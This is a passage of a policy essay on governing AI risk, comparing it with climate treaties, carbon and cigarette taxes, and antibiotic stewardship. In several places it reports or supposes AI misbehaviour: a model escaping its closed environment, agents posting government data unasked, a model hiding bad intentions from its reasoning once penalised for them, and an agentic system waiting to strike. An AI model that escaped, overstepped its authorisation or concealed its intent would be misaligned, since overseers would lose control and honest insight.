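| Deaths needed to move a legislature | Chance that the first such accident kills a million, if α = 1 | If α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

Nobody knows α for AI, and the pattern would shift towards larger accidents as systems became more capable. A system with strategic agency might also deliberately avoid small accidents until it could succeed at something bigger. The useful part of the calculation is the effect of *s*. If people react to smaller events, the first one they react to is less likely to be too large.

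In 2026 people did react to small events. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". He argued that their safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, not that it was fake, and that staff who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He revealed no accident or secret document. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) points out that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic endorsed the warning in public. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of attention to AI risk, which grew when the heads of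 the leading companies called for a slowdown. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which has warned of these dangers for years and would welcome such a surge.

Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, the second such halt in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed several odd incidents from the summer. In one, its agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The agencies involved found no harm. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had reported the earlier halt in August, after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment.

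The dates don't fit very well with the idea that publicity forced the September pause. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause began on 20 September, five days before the disclosure, because a research model had gained limited internet access. By that account, the company was reacting to something its own staff had seen. Training resumed on 1 October.

These events had a limited effect on the American government. Trump said that month that the country wasn't going to be "putting on brakes". In a poll published in October, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).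 A single poll can't show whether the autumn's events changed anyone's mind. Still, a company stopped training and the subject reached the front pages without anyone dying, contrary to what the lesson about disasters would lead us to expect.

Small events help only if somebody treats them as evidence. On earlier space shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the type of rubber seal that failed when Challenger exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues cite Challenger's nine previous successful missions as one reason engineers neglected warnings. For AI, treating small events as evidence would mean a duty to report near misses, investigators who publish what they find, and a bill drafted before the issue gets attention.

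### Treaties that tighten every five years

Starting with a weak treaty has worked before. The Vienna Convention of 1985 put no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the most important ones, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out. Each round was easier because chemical companies had found substitutes since the last one.

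The Paris Agreement's five-yearly pledges depend on two assumptions. The first is that a pledge will still make sense five years later. A pledge to cut emissions by 40 per cent will, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect in 2030 as in 2025, but a pledge about AI might not, because METR's time horizon could double fourteen times between rounds. The second is that later rounds can make up for a weak first one. If a country emits ten million tonnes too much in one round, it can cut an extra ten million in the next, and the eventual warming will be about the same. But a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't make up for it by publishing fewer models later.

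A faster treaty is possible, and the Montreal Protocol offers part of the design. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, with a two-thirds majority that includes most rich countries and most poorer ones. The new limits bind every member about six months later, and no parliament has to ratify them. Under MARPOL, the shipping treaty, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough countries object. An AI treaty on either model could leave the limits to a standing committee that met every few months. It could also set triggers in advance, so that inspections became stricter without another meeting if, for example, automated research reached a certain rate.

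Such a treaty would require more of its members than the Paris Agreement does. The United States and China would have to accept decisions they had voted against, on a technology that both regard as a source of military power. If both insisted on a veto, the committee could move only as fast as the slower of the two. The few countries with frontier developers could agree on a treaty faster than nearly two hundred countries could, and others could join later, so broad membership is probably the first part of the climate model to give up. Triggers also need an agreed measure, and perplexity doesn't yet provide one.

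### A tax needs something to count

Economists like to put a price on a harm because it lets people find the cheapest way to avoid it. Suppose a government taxes carbon at €50 a tonne. Factory A can cut two tonnes of emissions for €20 each, while factory B would have to spend €80 to cut one. A will cut both tonnes and B will pay the tax. Cutting those two tonnes costs €40, whereas a rule ordering each factory to cut one would have cost €100. The tax works at the margin, by affecting each factory's decision about whether to emit the next tonne. A cigarette tax does the same for the next packet. In rich countries, a 10 per cent rise in cigarette prices reduces smoking by about 4 per cent.

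The right tax equals the harm done by one more unit, so setting it requires knowing what the unit is and roughly how much harm it does. For carbon, the unit is clear but the harm per tonne is poorly known. A carbon tax is still useful because every tonne avoided helps. For cigarettes, both the unit and the harm are known fairly well. Weldon, Liddell and Outterson (2025) include taxes and tradable permits among nine policies they adapt from environmental law to antibiotics, but a dose that cures pneumonia would hardly deserve the same tax as one used to fatten a pig.

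For a large AI training run, the tax would be the chance of disaster multiplied by its cost, so it would be only as reliable as somebody's guess at that chance. If the cost is $100 trillion and informed guesses about the chance run from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the tax should be somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion. A rich company would pay $1 billion and carry on, but nobody would train anything if the tax were $1 trillion.

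Taxing computing power instead would give officials something they can measure, but it would also reward companies for finding ways to do more with less of it. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) identifies another problem with taxes. If harm rises steeply beyond some level, a limit on quantity is safer than a price, because a price that is slightly too low lets everyone exceed that level. AI may have several such thresholds, and a regulator worried about them should prefer a cap.

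Pricing could work for routine harms that somebody already counts. An insurer could charge a hospital more for using a diagnostic system with a higher error rate, which would give the hospital a reason to buy a more accurate one. A government could charge data centres for their emissions, which would be an ordinary carbon tax. Neither charge would do much to prevent an accident during training.

### Rationing, and what is actually scarce

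Antibiotic stewardship means using antibiotics in ways that keep them working. A hospital typically asks doctors to choose a drug that kills as few kinds of bacteria as possible, to review the choice after two or three days, when the laboratory has identified the infection, and to get a specialist's permission for last-resort drugs. The World Health Organization sorts antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve. A 2024 United Nations declaration set a goal of Access drugs, the safest to use widely, making up at least 70 per cent of human antibiotic use.

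Antibiotic stewardship works because using antibiotics makes them less effective. Using AI has no comparable effect, so a chatbot that has answered a million questions is no less able to answer the next one.

Rationing AI to slow its development might backfire. If a government limited public use of existing models, a company could still train new ones in its own data centres, and it could move the idle chips from serving customers to research. The company would also lose revenue, and investors might then pay for fewer chips, so rationing might still slow development over several years. In the first year, though, the freed chips could easily matter more than the lost revenue. Limiting development directly would be a better way to slow it.

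The lesson from antibiotics fits some things around AI surprisingly well, because use does wear them out. People lose skills when they hand work over to AI, so a hospital could have its radiologists read some scans unaided. Safety tests lose value once models have learned to recognise them. The clearest parallel is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which lets people see what a model is trying to do. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning, it often kept misbehaving but stopped stating those intentions. Each time developers use the reasoning as a training signal, they may therefore make it less reliable as a warning. They could read it often but almost never train against it, much as doctors hold back a reserve antibiotic. A company that did so would give up an easy way to make its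 models look better behaved, so it would need some assurance that its rivals were doing the same.

### The long game

Several of these lessons rest on more general advice to be patient. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, Steve Newman argued that nobody in 2023 could solve the problem of AI risk, but people could start creating the conditions in which others would solve it later. They could do this by building organisations and gradually changing what the public considers reasonable. In the 1970s nobody would have believed that General Motors would announce an end to petrol cars, but by 2021 it had. Newman recommended looking for small early victories, such as a law requiring a hidden mark on AI-generated images once the technology allowed it, because each one makes the next seem normal. He also recommended hopeful messages, since gloomy ones make people give up.

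Some of this has held up. Groups that wanted stricter rules had money and candidates ready for the 2026 elections. But opinion moved far faster than it did on climate. In 2023 critics from all sides attacked a call for a six-month pause, and three years later the heads of the AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Coxon's post also drew a lot of attention in September 2026 despite being very gloomy, although attention isn't the same as lasting support.

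Newman anticipated the main objections. He wrote that AI would probably move faster than climate change, so safety work would have to speed up or regulation would have to slow AI down. He also warned that a sudden leap in capability might come before anyone recognised the danger. For the most extreme risks, he conceded that partial success would not help, whereas every tenth of a degree of warming avoided does.

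How patient to be depends on the chance of running out of time. Suppose five years of preparation would multiply a movement's influence by *m*, and in each of those years there is a probability *h* that companies and governments make the decisive choices before the movement is ready. Preparing is better than spending everything now if

*m* × (1 − *h*)^5 > 1

With *h* at 5 per cent a year, preparation has to multiply influence by only about 1.3. At 20 per cent the multiple rises to three, and at 40 per cent to thirteen. Climate campaigners in 1980 were near the 5 per cent case. People who expect a five-year takeoff to start soon are closer to the 40 per cent case, so a long period of preparation is a poor choice for them unless they can make it much shorter.

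Haste also carries a risk. One reader of Newman's essay complained that climate activists kept announcing points of no return a decade or so away, and that young people who saw those dates pass stopped listening. AI campaigners who name a year could lose the public's attention the same way if the takeoff is slow. They can lower that risk by spending first on things that would be useful on any timetable, such as draft laws and trained inspectors.
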